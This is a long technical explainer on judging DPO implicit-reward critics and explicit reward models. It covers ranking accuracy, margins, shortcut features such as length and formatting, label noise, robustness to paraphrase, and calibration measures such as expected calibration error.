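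### How far a wrongly ranked pair has to move

A short theorem in the same paper explains why the order changes so rarely. Let c be the number of nats by which the reference model favors the rejected response:

c = log [π₀(rejected) / π₀(chosen)].

The margin is β times the sum of two terms, the trained model's gap in favor of the chosen response and c. The trained model ranks the pair correctly when its gap is at least zero, and this happens exactly when the margin is at least βc. Since the loss is −log σ(margin), the ranking is correct if and only if

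loss ≤ −log σ(βc).

With β at 0.1, the thresholds are as follows.

| c | Margin needed | Highest loss with a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 |

In the first row, the reference model favors the chosen response so strongly that the ranking stays correct even if training moves the pair a long way in the wrong direction. In the last row, the loss has to fall to a hundredth of its starting value before the ranking becomes correct. A loss of 0.2 would therefore mean a correct ranking in the first three rows but a wrong one in the last.

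A c of 50 is not unusual. Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model, measured its gap on a common preference dataset, and found a standard deviation of about 47 nats. The gap can be much larger when the responses differ in length. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user thanks the assistant for advice on VPN services. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Here c is 458, most of which must come from the difference in length. After training, the average loss on this pair over three seeds was 3.05, which suggests that the implicit reward also favored the short reply.

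A model can rank a pair wrongly even after perfect training. Chen and colleagues also calculate that if a share q of raters prefers the chosen response, perfect DPO training should move the gap by log[q / (1 − q)] / β. When q is three quarters and β is 0.1, that is 11 nats, or a margin of 1.10, the same ideal margin that scoring-rule theory gives. If c is 50, the trained model should still favor the rejected response by 39 nats. Reversing the order would require a margin of 5, which is justified only if more than 99% of raters prefer the chosen response.

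Yang and colleagues call this outcome the best trade-off between earning reward and staying near the reference model. They find it in 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset. That figure is close to the share of pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, because the ideal movement in their data averages only 0.20 nats.

Imperfect training probably also explains part of the problem. Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy that four published models would reach with perfect training, using a dataset with several human votes on each pair. The median ideal accuracy over a range of β values was 93% to 99%, depending on the model, while the actual accuracy was 40% to 42%. The ideal figures may be too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote of four raters as a 99.9% preference, which four votes cannot establish. At a β of 0.1, this assumption adds 69 nats to the movement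 that DPO should achieve.

### Which of these findings apply to critics

Reward accuracy is the relevant measure for a critic that uses the implicit reward, and it does not depend on the reference model's preference, c. Chen and colleagues would count a pair with a c of 50 and a margin of 2 as one that DPO failed to correct, but the critic judges it correctly with 88% confidence.

So the finding that DPO corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings does not show that the implicit reward is a poor critic. In those runs, the average margin also grew among the pairs that stayed in the wrong order, so the implicit reward was probably right about many of them. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports 71% accuracy on held-out pairs for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after ordinary DPO. That is well above the ranking accuracies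 Chen and colleagues measured on HH-RLHF, although the models and data differ. Chen and colleagues also found ranking accuracies above 75% on one synthetic dataset for models trained on preferences.

Chen and colleagues also warn that poor ranking accuracy could cause harmful feedback loops when language models judge other models' responses. This warning applies to critics that score responses by their raw probability. It doesn't necessarily apply to critics that use the implicit reward or to judges that write their verdicts, since neither compares raw probabilities.

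Average loss and average margin can improve on pairs that a critic already ranks correctly, where a larger margin changes no verdict. This finding applies to explicit reward models as well as to DPO. But the experiments used one dataset and followed training pairs, so they don't show how well a critic will do on new pairs.

In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 500 responses from a Pythia model in training with those of the reference model. Early on, the trained model's win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later the win rate fell, although ranking accuracy was still rising and the loss on both training and test pairs was still falling. The researchers speculate that pushing margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. A critic that only computes implicit rewards doesn't generate text, so the damage may not affect its verdicts, but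 its held-out loss is not evidence that it writes well.

### The chosen reward as a warning sign

Tang (2026) found a practical use for the chosen reward in a small study of tool-using agents, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. Tang trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on 161 preference pairs to handle simulated customer-service requests. For each pair, Tang compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, found the point where they took different actions, and used the successful attempt's action as the chosen response.

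Tang tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length, and reported the statistics for three of them. The rejected rewards below are derived from the other two columns.

| Run | β | Steps | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0.20 | 100 | +0.03 | −2.80 | 2.83 | 0.93 |
| Overfit | 0.20 | 150 | −0.28 | −4.21 | 3.93 | 0.91 |
| Catastrophic | 0.15 | 150 | −1.16 | −6.21 | 5.05 | 0.94 |

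The larger a run's margin, the less useful it was. The deployed run had the smallest margin and raised the average task score from 0.338 to 0.355. The run with the largest margin and the highest accuracy lost much of its earlier ability on airline and retail tasks. Tang concludes that a positive chosen reward was the most useful sign of a good checkpoint across the 16 runs.

The first two runs differ only in training length, so they give the cleanest comparison. With fifty more steps, the margin grew by more than a third, the chosen reward turned negative, and the score on banking tasks fell from 0.072 to 0.01. The third run also had a different β and a higher learning rate, so one can't attribute its failure to any single setting.

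The evidence is also thin because Tang tested only one model, reported no error bars, and compared the checkpoints on the same tasks that had supplied the training pairs. The study could hardly test whether accuracy is useful, since the gap between 0.91 and 0.94 would amount to about five pairs even if accuracy was measured on all 161. The deployed run's chosen reward was also barely above zero.

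This result may not hold for critics. An agent has to produce the chosen action, so its performance is directly hurt when that action becomes less likely, but a critic only has to score the action above the alternative. The catastrophic run might even have been the best critic of the three, but Tang did not test this. A falling chosen reward gives a developer reason to test a DPO critic on responses from outside the training pairs, where displacement can distort its scores.

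### Margins and the size of quality differences

People often take a large margin to mean that one response is much better than the other. Chittepu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models have rated each response. The difference between the two ratings measures how much better the chosen response is. They compared this difference with the trained model's margin on held-out pairs, using six training seeds.

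They also tested models trained on labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. They sampled these comparisons in two ways, either using every pair equally often as the stronger preference or picking pairs at random, so that strong preferences appeared more often. In the table, the Pearson correlation measures how closely margin and rating difference follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how closely their rank orders agree.

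| Training method | Accuracy | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| DPO with the rating differences built into the loss as target margins | 71.9% | 0.343 | 0.345 |
| Strength labels, every pair equally often | 80.0% | 0.245 | 0.366 |
| Strength labels, random pairs | 71.1% | 0.364 | 0.369 |

For ordinary DPO, the Pearson correlation between the margin and the rating difference is 0.294, so the margin accounts for about 9% of the variance in rating differences. If one pair has a margin of 3 and another has a margin of 1, that is therefore only weak evidence that the first pair has the larger difference in quality. Even the model trained with the rating differences as targets reached a correlation of only 0.343.

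Accuracy and correlation also did not always improve together. The third method was almost nine points more accurate than ordinary DPO but had a lower Pearson correlation. The fourth had the highest correlations but no gain in accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues explain that the third method got more of the close pairs right but fewer of the pairs with a large difference. A user who mainly wants to avoid choosing a much worse response might prefer the fourth.

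Correlations were even lower with less data. Trained on only 5,000 pairs, ordinary DPO had an accuracy of 62.8% and a Pearson correlation of 0.117.

The correlation may be weak partly because the ratings come from language models and contain errors. Another possible reason is that a Bradley-Terry margin is supposed to express how many raters would agree, and raters may agree almost unanimously about a small but obvious difference. Neither point supports the common reading of margins as amounts of quality.

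### What held-out margins can add to accuracy

Margins still contain information that accuracy does not. If a critic's margin on a difficult pair improves from −3 to −0.2, accuracy does not change, even though the critic is now close to the right verdict.

Theoretical work by Im and Li supports watching margins on unseen pairs. They analyze how training on one pair changes the margin of another. The effect depends on how similarly the model represents the two prompts internally and on whether the two pairs favor the same kind of answer. In their main example, a model should accept or reject statements according to a personality trait, such as risk aversion. Training on one cautious statement raises the margin on other cautious statements if the model represents them similarly.

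Im and Li use this to derive conditions under which the model, after a limited number of steps, ranks all its training pairs correctly and, with high probability, new pairs from the same distribution too. The conditions depend on how many separate concepts the data contain and how similar the responses are in structure. The theory is a reason to expect margins on new pairs to grow when a model learns something the pairs have in common. It does not show that a larger positive margin is better, because Im and Li count an error only when the margin is zero or negative.

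To use margins as a measure of skill, a developer should first compute them on held-out pairs, since training margins may reflect memory. The second step is to remove the scale, because the raw mean is an improper score that rises with exaggeration. One simple way is to divide the mean margin by the standard deviation of the margins. Multiplying every reward by four, or reporting the same log-probabilities with a different β, then leaves the result unchanged. (The spread that this division removes can matter separately to someone who trains a policy on the rewards.)

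If the margins follow a bell curve, this ratio determines accuracy. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to 69% and a ratio of 1 to 84%. Estimating accuracy from the ratio is also less noisy than counting correct verdicts. For the same precision, it needs roughly a third fewer pairs when accuracy is about 71%, and roughly half as many when accuracy is 95%. This helps when comparing checkpoints on a small held-out set.

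Real margins may be far from a bell curve, especially when a few long responses produce extreme values. In the previous section's example, the moderate critic, with margins of 1, 1, 1 and −1, has a ratio of 0.58. The scaled-up critic, whose margins are four times as large, has the same ratio because the division removes the difference in scale, as intended. But the uneven critic, with margins of 10, 10, −1 and −1, still comes first with a ratio of 0.82. On a bell curve, that ratio would imply an accuracy of 79%, but this critic gets only half the pairs right. When the ratio and the counted accuracy disagree this much, the developer should look at the individual margins before relying on either number.

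## When preference accuracy reflects skill and when it reflects shortcuts

Exaggerating the differences between its scores can raise a critic's reward margin but not its accuracy. However, a critic can still pick the right response for a bad reason. If the chosen responses in a dataset are usually longer, a critic that always picks the longer response will be right on most pairs, including new ones from the same dataset.

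*DynaCF* (2026) describes shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that predict the labels in its training data but don't match the intended task. The paper's examples for reward models include length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases. The preference pairs a developer uses to measure accuracy largely determine whether it is evidence of skill or of a shortcut.

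### Training pairs, held-out pairs and shifted pairs

High accuracy on the pairs a critic was trained on shows only that it can fit the labels. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models for five passes over 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Both kinds averaged above 99.3% accuracy on those pairs, but on 200 held-out pairs the explicit models averaged 75.2% and the implicit ones 64.6%.

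High accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs can't be explained by memorization, but it can still come from shortcuts. The same raters and response-writing models usually produced both sets, so any habit that links a surface feature to the labels will appear in both.

Shifted pairs differ from the training pairs in some known way. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt shift, where the questions come from a new domain, from response shift, where a different model writes the answers. A critic that relied on a pattern specific to one dataset will lose accuracy when the pattern disappears. Some patterns remain after a shift, though. If the raters for two datasets both favor long answers, a critic that scores longer answers higher may do well on both.

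### What wrong labels do to accuracy

Accuracy measures agreement with the labels, and some labels are wrong. Let a be the critic's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. The critic agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a critic is right 90% of the time and a fifth of the labels are wrong, it scores 74% (0.72 + 0.02). A perfect critic would score 80%. Wrong labels also multiply differences between critics by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. Here that factor is 0.6, so a real improvement of five points appears as three.

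A developer who knows e can solve the formula for a, but the critic's errors are often not independent of the label errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that labels become noisier when the two responses are very similar, and a critic is likely to make more errors on those pairs too. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with no wrong labels and a critic that is always right. On the other half, 40% of the labels are wrong and the critic is right 80% of the time. Its true accuracy is still 90% and a fifth of all labels are still wrong, but it now scores 78%. Solving the formula would overestimate its true accuracy at 97%.

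Critics and raters can also make the same mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If a fifth of the labels are known to be wrong, a critic that reproduced every label would score 100%, but its true accuracy would be 80%. A held-out score well above 80% would therefore suggest that the critic has learned to predict the raters' mistakes.

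### An early comparison under shift

Lin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit reward models. They trained both kinds from the language models Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF, or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They then tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other preference datasets.

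On held-out pairs, the implicit and explicit models scored almost the same, averaging 76.7% and 76.6% over the nine combinations of model and training set. On the other datasets, the averages fell to 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit models were more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit models trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most.

The critic with higher held-out accuracy sometimes did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. For Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit model scored higher than the other model on held-out pairs (75.3% vs. 71.7%) but lower on the other datasets (66.3% vs. 68.3%).

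To separate the two shifts, Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B critics on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. They also trained critics on UltraFeedback and tested them on new answers that Llama 3 models wrote to prompts from the same dataset. The implicit models did worse in both tests.

With Gemma-2B trained on Arena, however, the implicit model was about one point better on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. It also led 60.1% to 56.3% on RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs for reward models.

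Both kinds scored at least ten points lower on average on other datasets, a drop much larger than the gap between them. Part of that drop may not be lost skill, because datasets differ in how many of their labels are wrong and in the standards their raters used. Comparing the two kinds is safer, since both were scored against the same labels.

### The Persona experiment

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in a small controlled experiment. They took statements from the Persona dataset and asked whether the model agreed with them. They wrote four responses that agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". The chosen response was always one that agreed. They trained critics from four language models on 80 statements, then tested them on those statements and 40 new ones, using both the original responses and paraphrases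 such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

| Responses | Statements | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

New statements caused no difficulty, but new wording reversed almost all of the implicit models' verdicts. The implicit models scored 2%, while a critic that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so they had learned something that systematically led them to the wrong verdict.

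### Why paraphrases can reverse the verdict

To explain the reversal, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of a response outside the training data. They assumed that training adjusts only the network's last layer, so the hidden representations (the lists of numbers that encode the text) stay fixed.

For an explicit reward model, the change in the new response's reward is proportional to

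h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)],

where h is the hidden representation of a prompt and response, and the dot is the inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. The new response gains reward if its representation is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Hidden representations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain even if it has no words in common with it.

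For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over all pairings of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. If a is the token in the new response, b is the token in the chosen response, and p and q are the model's next-token probabilities at those two positions, the coefficient is

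[1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ p(t)q(t),

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary.

Suppose the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.5 each in both contexts. If the chosen response and the new response both contain "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5, or +0.5. If the new response contains "certainly" instead, the coefficient is −0.5. The two probabilities sum to 1, so training that makes "yes" more likely makes "certainly" less likely, even though the words mean the same thing. For rejected responses the signs flip, so a synonym of a rejected word can gain reward.

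The choice of paraphrases may have made the reversal more extreme. Both paraphrased agreements begin with "My", and so do two of the four disagreements used in training. If the implicit models had learned to penalize that opening, they would have scored the right answer lower. They would still have been judging by tokens, but other paraphrases might have given a figure closer to 50%.

### A theorem about unseen words

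Theorem 2 of the same paper gives a setting in which the difference between the two kinds of critic is provable. It has three assumptions:

- the hidden representations stay fixed;
- every training response is a single token;
- both kinds of critic are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.

Both critics then reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs if the learning rate is small enough. But the implicit model scores exactly 50% on pairs where neither response appeared in training, no matter how long it trains.

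The proof uses the fact that the last layer holds a separate row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and DPO updates a row only if its token appeared as a training response. The rows for two unseen tokens therefore stay the same. Their probabilities can still change, because all probabilities must add up to one, but both change by the same factor, so the margin between them stays at zero, which counts as half a success.

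Training pushes the explicit model's output layer toward the direction that separates the chosen and rejected training responses by the widest possible gap. The model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly, but the theorem gives no guarantee if the hidden representations don't place good answers on the same side. In the Persona experiment, they did so for 100% of the paraphrased pairs in instruction-tuned models and about 97% in base models, even before training.

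Im and Li's more favorable result for DPO is compatible with this because it concerns new prompts with familiar responses, whereas Theorem 2 concerns new responses. In the Persona experiment, the implicit models handled new statements perfectly and failed on new wording, as both results would suggest. Theorem 2 doesn't explain scores as low as 2%. Those scores come from longer responses and full training, where the negative coefficients can take effect.

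### Results on real preference data

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds of critic from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The figures are averages over the six models and three training seeds.

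| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
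| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code, average | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The critics trained on RewardMATH support the theory most clearly. The explicit and implicit critics both scored 97% on held-out pairs, but on mathematics pairs from another source, the explicit critics scored about 99% while the implicit ones scored at chance level.

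The UltraFeedback results are less clear. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by six to seven points, while translation into French lowered it by almost 11 points for the explicit models but only three for the implicit ones. The explicit models remained more accurate on reworded pairs mainly because they had started ahead. Razin and colleagues attribute that initial lead to token-level cues as well, since held-out responses resemble the training responses in content but differ in wording. But Lin and colleagues found no such lead on held-out pairs. They trained on far more data, roughly 100,000 pairs for UltraFeedback, so the lead may be largest when training data are scarce.

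On new domains, the implicit models trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the explicit ones or better, leading by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by almost 8 on code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why, but the format of the test may be one reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A critic could therefore score well by recognizing the format, so neither the implicit models' 73.7% nor the explicit models' 98.8% is clear evidence of mathematical judgment.

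The size of a margin also predicts accuracy poorly in these results. Razin and colleagues measured the average absolute gap between the two rewards, divided by the spread of all rewards. For the explicit models trained on UltraFeedback, this gap was 1.09 on RewardBench mathematics, where accuracy was close to chance, but only 0.41 on RewardBench code, where accuracy was 75.4%.

The researchers tested two other possible causes of the implicit models' weakness. An implicit reward uses the hidden representations at every token, while an explicit reward uses only the last token's, but explicit models that used every token still did better. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, but removing the reference model didn't help the implicit models. Judges whose reward is the probability of the word "Yes" were about as robust as explicit reward models.

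### Whether an implicit critic must learn to generate

A rival explanation is that DPO trains a model to write good responses as well as to rank them. Writing a correct proof is usually harder than checking one, so a critic that has to learn both might be worse at checking. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* makes this argument and adds that fitting the DPO objective takes more model capacity.

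In reply, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and a β of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives correct answers a total probability of 10⁻³⁰, the trained model can rank answers perfectly and still have practically no chance of writing a correct one. The bound is much weaker at the β of 0.01 used in their experiment, where the same margin allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

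The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. Razin and colleagues trained critics from Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model also wrote one route for each training and test network, and none was valid.

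This refutes the claim that a DPO critic must be able to generate good answers before it can recognize them, but it doesn't show that the generative objective is harmless in ordinary language tasks. All the routes used the same ten point labels, so the test contained none of the unfamiliar words that implicit models handle worst.

The two explanations also overlap. The rival paper attributes DPO's weakness partly to learning through token probabilities over a large vocabulary with many rare tokens. It proposes removing the softmax, the step that makes the probabilities add up to one. In Razin and colleagues' formula, this would delete every term of the coefficient except the first. Raising a chosen word's reward would then no longer lower the reward of its synonyms, but it wouldn't raise it either.

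Other changes to training may help more. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) trains an implicit critic to predict, at each point in a solution, whether the solution will turn out correct. This critic located errors and ranked complete solutions better than earlier implicit critics did, so the weakness may lie partly in the training objective.

### How much surface features can predict

Explicit reward models rely on shortcuts too, because preference data contain many of them. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of training responses to see how much of each response a critic needs. They trained explicit reward models on three datasets, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and tested them on RewardBench.

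| Share of each training response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% |

Critics trained on only the first half of each response did about as well as critics trained on full responses, or better. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, average accuracy was 88% with full responses and 70.5% with only the first tenth.

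Overall accuracy stayed stable, but there were large changes within categories. When Qi and colleagues cut the Skywork responses to 40%, accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs fell from 81% to 70%, while accuracy on its reasoning pairs rose from 70% to 81%.

The study also can't establish whether the early tokens contain a shortcut or real evidence. In Qi and colleagues' example, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, the first sentence of each response already gives the right or wrong answer. Length also remains a possible cue, because cutting both responses by the same percentage leaves the longer one longer. We can safely conclude that a critic can reach the usual accuracy on this benchmark without learning anything from the second half of a response, so it may miss an error near the end.

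In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for shortcuts more directly. They had a language model propose surface patterns as short computer tests, such as whether a response exceeds a certain length, and checked which patterns predicted the labels in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Length and formatting predicted labels in the subset on staying on topic, as did Markdown headers in the subset on factual accuracy. In the safety subset, the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high when a response contained an apologetic refusal. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed this check.

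A pattern that predicts labels may be what the raters wanted, such as refusing a dangerous request, rather than a shortcut. Critics also don't always use the patterns available to them. In an earlier part of the same study, on classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10, but removing it from the text didn't shift either classifier's predictions in the expected way. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run this removal test on any reward model, so their RewardBench 2 results describe the benchmark and don't show whether critics use its patterns.

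### Checks that expose shortcuts

A paraphrase test changes the wording of both responses and keeps the labels. *reWordBench* (2025) applied many such changes to RewardBench and found large drops in accuracy across leading reward models, often to below chance. The more adversarial changes usually lowered accuracy the most, but natural ones also caused large drops. Training a critic to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust to other kinds of change too.

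The developer has to confirm that the rewriting preserved the meaning. Razin and colleagues read 40 of their 400 paraphrases and found one faulty, and a second language model flagged 9 of the full 400. Even a faithful paraphrase can remove a real difference in quality, because a model that rewrites both responses may make a clumsy answer as readable as a good one. A small drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Translation is a stricter test of reliance on particular words because it changes nearly every token, but it also tests whether the critic knows the other language.

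Length matching doesn't require rewriting the responses. The developer reports accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 70% of pairs, and a critic is right on 90% of those but 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 75%, only five points above the rule "pick the longer one". If both groups counted equally, it would score 65%.

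Another benchmark, RM-Bench, applies the same idea to style. In its Easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance on the Hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports results for an ordinary reward model and for two others trained with more weight on some pairs to reduce bias.

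| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 66.5% |
| Reweighted by the paper's method | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
| Reweighted by length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 61.7% |

The first two critics differ by less than a point in average accuracy, but the gap between Easy and Hard pairs is 46 points for the ordinary critic and 20 for the reweighted one. Reweighting by length alone overcorrected and produced a critic with the opposite bias. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead trains on selected ties, so that the critic learns not to reward the surface feature.

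A response-only baseline measures how well a critic can do without the prompt, and the cleanest version trains a second critic that never sees it. In *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward model judged which of two reading-comprehension questions was harder. It scored 70.7% with the passage and 63.7% without it, so about two thirds of its advantage over chance did not require the passage.

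Another test is to remove the prompt from a trained critic's input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with critics of mathematical solutions in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A small Llama model solved 24.8% of test problems on its own and 35.2% when a critic picked the best of eight attempts. The figure was still 32.2% when the critic couldn't see the question, but it fell to 24.0% when the critic saw the wrong question, so the critic did use the question when it had one.

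Xu and colleagues conclude that critics that succeed without the prompt mostly check whether a solution is coherent and don't really understand the problem. That may be too strong, because a written solution often repeats the problem's numbers and goal, and a capable critic could reconstruct the question from them. Success without the prompt therefore shows that a shortcut is possible, but doesn't show that the critic used it.

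*Poolwise* (2026) offers some evidence of skill. When its reward models scored the same response with its original prompt and with random other prompts, the response scored highest with the original 94% to 97% of the time, against about 20% by chance, so these critics clearly use the prompt. But recognizing which question an answer belongs to is much easier than telling a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

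## How to measure a critic's calibration

Accuracy is the share of a critic's verdicts that are right, and it doesn't reflect how confident the critic was in each one. A developer who wants to act on some verdicts and send the rest to a human reviewer also needs that confidence to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the critic is right. For example, about 90% of the verdicts to which a critic gives a 90% chance of being right should be right. Measuring calibration requires a probability for every verdict, and how to get one depends on the kind of critic.

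### Getting a probability from each kind of critic

For an explicit reward model or a DPO critic, the probability that one response beats another is the sigmoid of the reward margin. A single score doesn't give a probability, so estimating the chance that one answer is correct requires fitting a separate conversion, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. With more than two responses, the developer can get probabilities by exponentiating each reward and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) does this for test items with four responses.

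For a judge that writes "A" or "B", the developer can divide the probability of one token by the sum of both to estimate the judge's confidence in that answer. This works badly if the judge reasons before its verdict, because the reasoning has usually determined the letter before the judge writes it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in models that answer questions, where the probabilities of the final answer's tokens were far too high.

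A reasoning judge can output its confidence as a number, though that number tends to be too high. The developer can also run the judge several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence, which takes several times as much compute. Another option is to train a probe, a small linear model that predicts from the judge's hidden representation whether the verdict is right. This requires verdicts that someone has already checked.

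### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts on held-out pairs, each with a confidence between 50% and 100%. The developer sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and counts how many in each bin were right.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 11 | 55% | 0 |
| 60–70% | 20 | 65% | 12 | 60% | 5 points |
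| 70–80% | 40 | 75% | 26 | 65% | 10 points |
| 80–90% | 40 | 85% | 30 | 75% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 80 | 95% | 64 | 80% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram groups a judge's verdicts by confidence and plots the share that are correct in each group against the group's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. This judge's points fall below the diagonal as its confidence rises, so it is overconfident, especially when it is nearly certain.

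Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.105.

On average, the judge's confidence is about ten points too high.

### What is wrong with ECE

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a judge gives half of its verdicts with 61% confidence and is right on 75% of them, and gives the other half with 69% confidence and is right on 55%. In a single bin from 60% to 70%, the average confidence and the share right are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. With bins five points wide, the two halves fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.14.

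Small samples also inflate ECE. The share of correct verdicts in each bin differs a little from its true value by chance, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these differences add up instead of canceling. A perfectly calibrated judge with the confidences in the table above would have an average ECE of about 0.045 on 200 verdicts, and using four times as many bins would roughly double that. An improvement from 0.06 to 0.04 on a test set of this size is therefore very weak evidence of better calibration.

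*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) reports both ECE and the Kuiper statistic, which doesn't use bins. The method sorts the verdicts by confidence and keeps a running total of the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. The statistic is the difference between the total's highest and lowest values, divided by the number of verdicts. The paper's version gives more weight to confident verdicts.

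In 2021, Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed deriving the bins from the data with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as confidence rises. The algorithm sorts the verdicts from least to most confident and assigns 1 to each right one and 0 to each wrong one. Whenever a value is higher than the next, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. For five verdicts with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, only the second and third are out of order, so the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Verdicts that end up with the same value form a bin.

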